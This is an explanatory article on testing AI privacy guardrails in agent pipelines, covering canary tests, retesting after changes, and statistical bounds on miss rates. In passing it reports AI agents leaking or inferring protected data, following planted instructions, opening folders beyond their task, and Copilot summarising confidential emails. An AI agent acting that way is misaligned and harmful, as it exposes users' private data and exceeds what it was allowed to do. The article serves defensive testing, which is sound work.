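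A pipeline can leak data even if each guardrail passes its own tests. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) recommends testing a failure path, which is a specific sequence of events that could end in a violation. The tester writes down the starting conditions, the trigger, the expected result and the evidence that would prove it occurred.

These tests often use a canary, an invented value that testers place in protected data so that they can search for it elsewhere. A test of the ticket pipeline might look like this:

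| Part of Kota's test record | Example |
|---|---|
| State of the data | A test customer's payment history contains an invented reference number |
| Actor and permissions | The cleaning agent, which may read the record to check a date |
| Trigger | The test customer files a complaint with the wrong date |
| Expected behaviour | The date is corrected, and the number goes no further than the cleaning agent |
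| Proof | A search for the number in messages, memory, logs, tool calls and the digest |
| Severity | High, because the same path would expose real payment data |
| Versions | The current model, prompt, retrieval system and policy |
| Person responsible | The engineer who maintains the cleaning agent |
| When to repeat the test | After any change to the agent, its permissions or the customer table |

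The test should also confirm that the cleaning agent read the number. If the agent never opened the payment history, the search will find nothing whether or not the guardrails work. Xu and Tao found the same weakness in checks whose inputs never activated the fault.

Searching for an exact value can also miss leaks, because an agent might split the number in two or describe the payment in words. In the OBPE tests, agents worked out protected email addresses they had never received. A canary test is good at finding copies, but testers need another method for paraphrases and inferences.

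Kota describes two other kinds of test. One checks whether the whole system respects a restriction. Suppose a customer withdraws permission to use tickets for training AI models. The tester files two similar tickets, one just before the change and one just after, then checks the training data and every export, because an on-screen message confirming the new setting doesn't prove that the system follows it. None of these should contain data from the second ticket, and the company should treat the first according to its stated rule for older data.

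Copies and derived data matter here. Kota cites a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about keeping their photos and videos after they deactivated their accounts. The resulting order required Everalbum to delete the affected content and the models or algorithms developed with it.

The other test checks whether an agent stays within its task. The tester asks an agent to summarise a contract in one folder, and puts canaries in neighbouring folders that the user can open but hasn't asked the agent to read. The instructions are ambiguous, and some file names are misleading. The agent should ask for approval before it looks in any other folder.

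Kota also reports that in VentureBeat's surveys, 42% to 52% of companies that test AI products before release had launched a product in the past year that passed testing and later failed. This shows that testing before release often misses problems, but the article doesn't separate privacy failures from other kinds, so the figures don't show how often guardrails miss them.

### Repeating tests after a change

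A test result applies to the system that the company tested. *SOCpilot* (2026), which measures whether language models follow policy when responding to security incidents, records the exact policy rules, prompts and model versions. If any of them changes, the researchers treat the result as a separate evaluation. A company could do the same and use the record to decide which tests to repeat:

| Change | What could go wrong in the ticket pipeline | Tests to repeat |
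|---|---|---|
| A new model for the guard agent | It accepts a vague reason for seeing phone numbers that the old model rejected | Past requests with agreed answers |
| A new model for a working agent | It follows planted text that the old model ignored | Outcome tests and adaptive tests |
| A new permission | The summary agent can open payment histories | Rule tests for that agent, and canary tests |
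| A new database schema | A masking rule no longer recognises the phone number field | Rule tests, and canaries in every field with personal data |

A schema change can break a guardrail even if nobody edits the guardrail itself. Suppose the customer table's "phone" field is renamed "contact_number". If the policy lists fields to hide, the new name isn't on the list, so the phone numbers will reach the agents. If the policy lists fields to release, the guardrail will withhold the numbers, which may disrupt the pipeline but won't leak them.

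Supplier changes also need testing. A canary in a labelled draft, checked after each software update, could have exposed the fault that let Microsoft's Copilot summarise confidential emails. NIST (2026) supports a shift to continuous monitoring and updating to secure AI systems, citing a mathematical proof based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

If a language model makes the guardrail's decisions, running a test once before a change and once after may not be enough. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered each prompt 20 times, and another model judged whether each response was a refusal. A single response matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of the prompts, and a majority of three responses matched it for 95%. A small difference between two versions of a guard agent could therefore be random variation. Ordinary code doesn't vary in this way when given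 the same inputs, so a company can run each of its tests once.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a company gives a guardrail 300 violations and it catches them all. The guardrail could still have a miss rate above zero. If it misses each violation with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all n is:

chance of no misses = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1%, this chance is 5% after 299 trials. Kaur therefore gives 299 as the number of clean trials needed to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For any number of trials without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is:

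upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation is called the rule of three. Kaur traces the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Independent violations, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single miss weakens the result considerably. With one miss in 300 trials, the measured miss rate is 0.33%, but the upper limit on the true rate rises to about 1.6%.

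The usual formula for a margin of error fails in this situation. It multiplies the measured miss rate by the measured catch rate, so with no misses the margin is zero, however small the test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, on which the formula depends.)

All 300 trials must be violations. If one tool output in 1,000 contains planted instructions, a company would need to sample about 300,000 ordinary outputs to find 300 attacks, and someone would have to label those outputs correctly. Testers therefore usually write their own violations, which may not resemble real ones.

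The trials must also be independent. Testers often write 30 scenarios and run each one ten times, perhaps with small changes in wording. If the guardrail always treats the ten versions of a scenario alike, the company has learned about 30 cases and not 300, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. In practice, the answer usually lies somewhere between. A standard approximation uses the correlation ρ between results for the same scenario, with m runs of each:

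effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 300 clean trials made up of 30 scenarios with ten runs each, the result is:

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective number of trials | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

When a guardrail misses nothing in a test, every result is the same, so testers can't measure how strongly results from the same scenario are correlated. The cautious choice is to count scenarios rather than runs. In their main analysis of OBPE, Millstone and colleagues counted two rewordings of a task, each run three times, as one scenario rather than six observations.

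*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit can affect a result. The researchers found no false detections in 20 components of the tested system, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. Counting each component separately under different conditions gave 54 cases and lowered the limit to 5.4%. The researchers based their safety claim on the 20 components and reported the 54-case figure only as a description.

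This method cannot measure very low failure rates. To show that a guardrail misses fewer than one violation in 10,000, a company would need to test it on about 30,000 independent violations without a miss. Smaller tests can barely distinguish one low rate from another. Kaur gives the example of a test with 520 prompts and no failures. A system that fails 0.1% of the time would get that result in 59% of such tests, and one that fails 0.05% of the time would get it in 77%.

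These limits apply only to violations like the ones in the test. If all 300 test tickets are in tidy English, a perfect score is weak evidence that the guardrail will catch violations in Spanish tickets or scanned attachments. An attacker can also choose cases that the testers left out, so an adaptive attacker may succeed more than 1% of the time even if testing on a fixed list gave a 1% limit.
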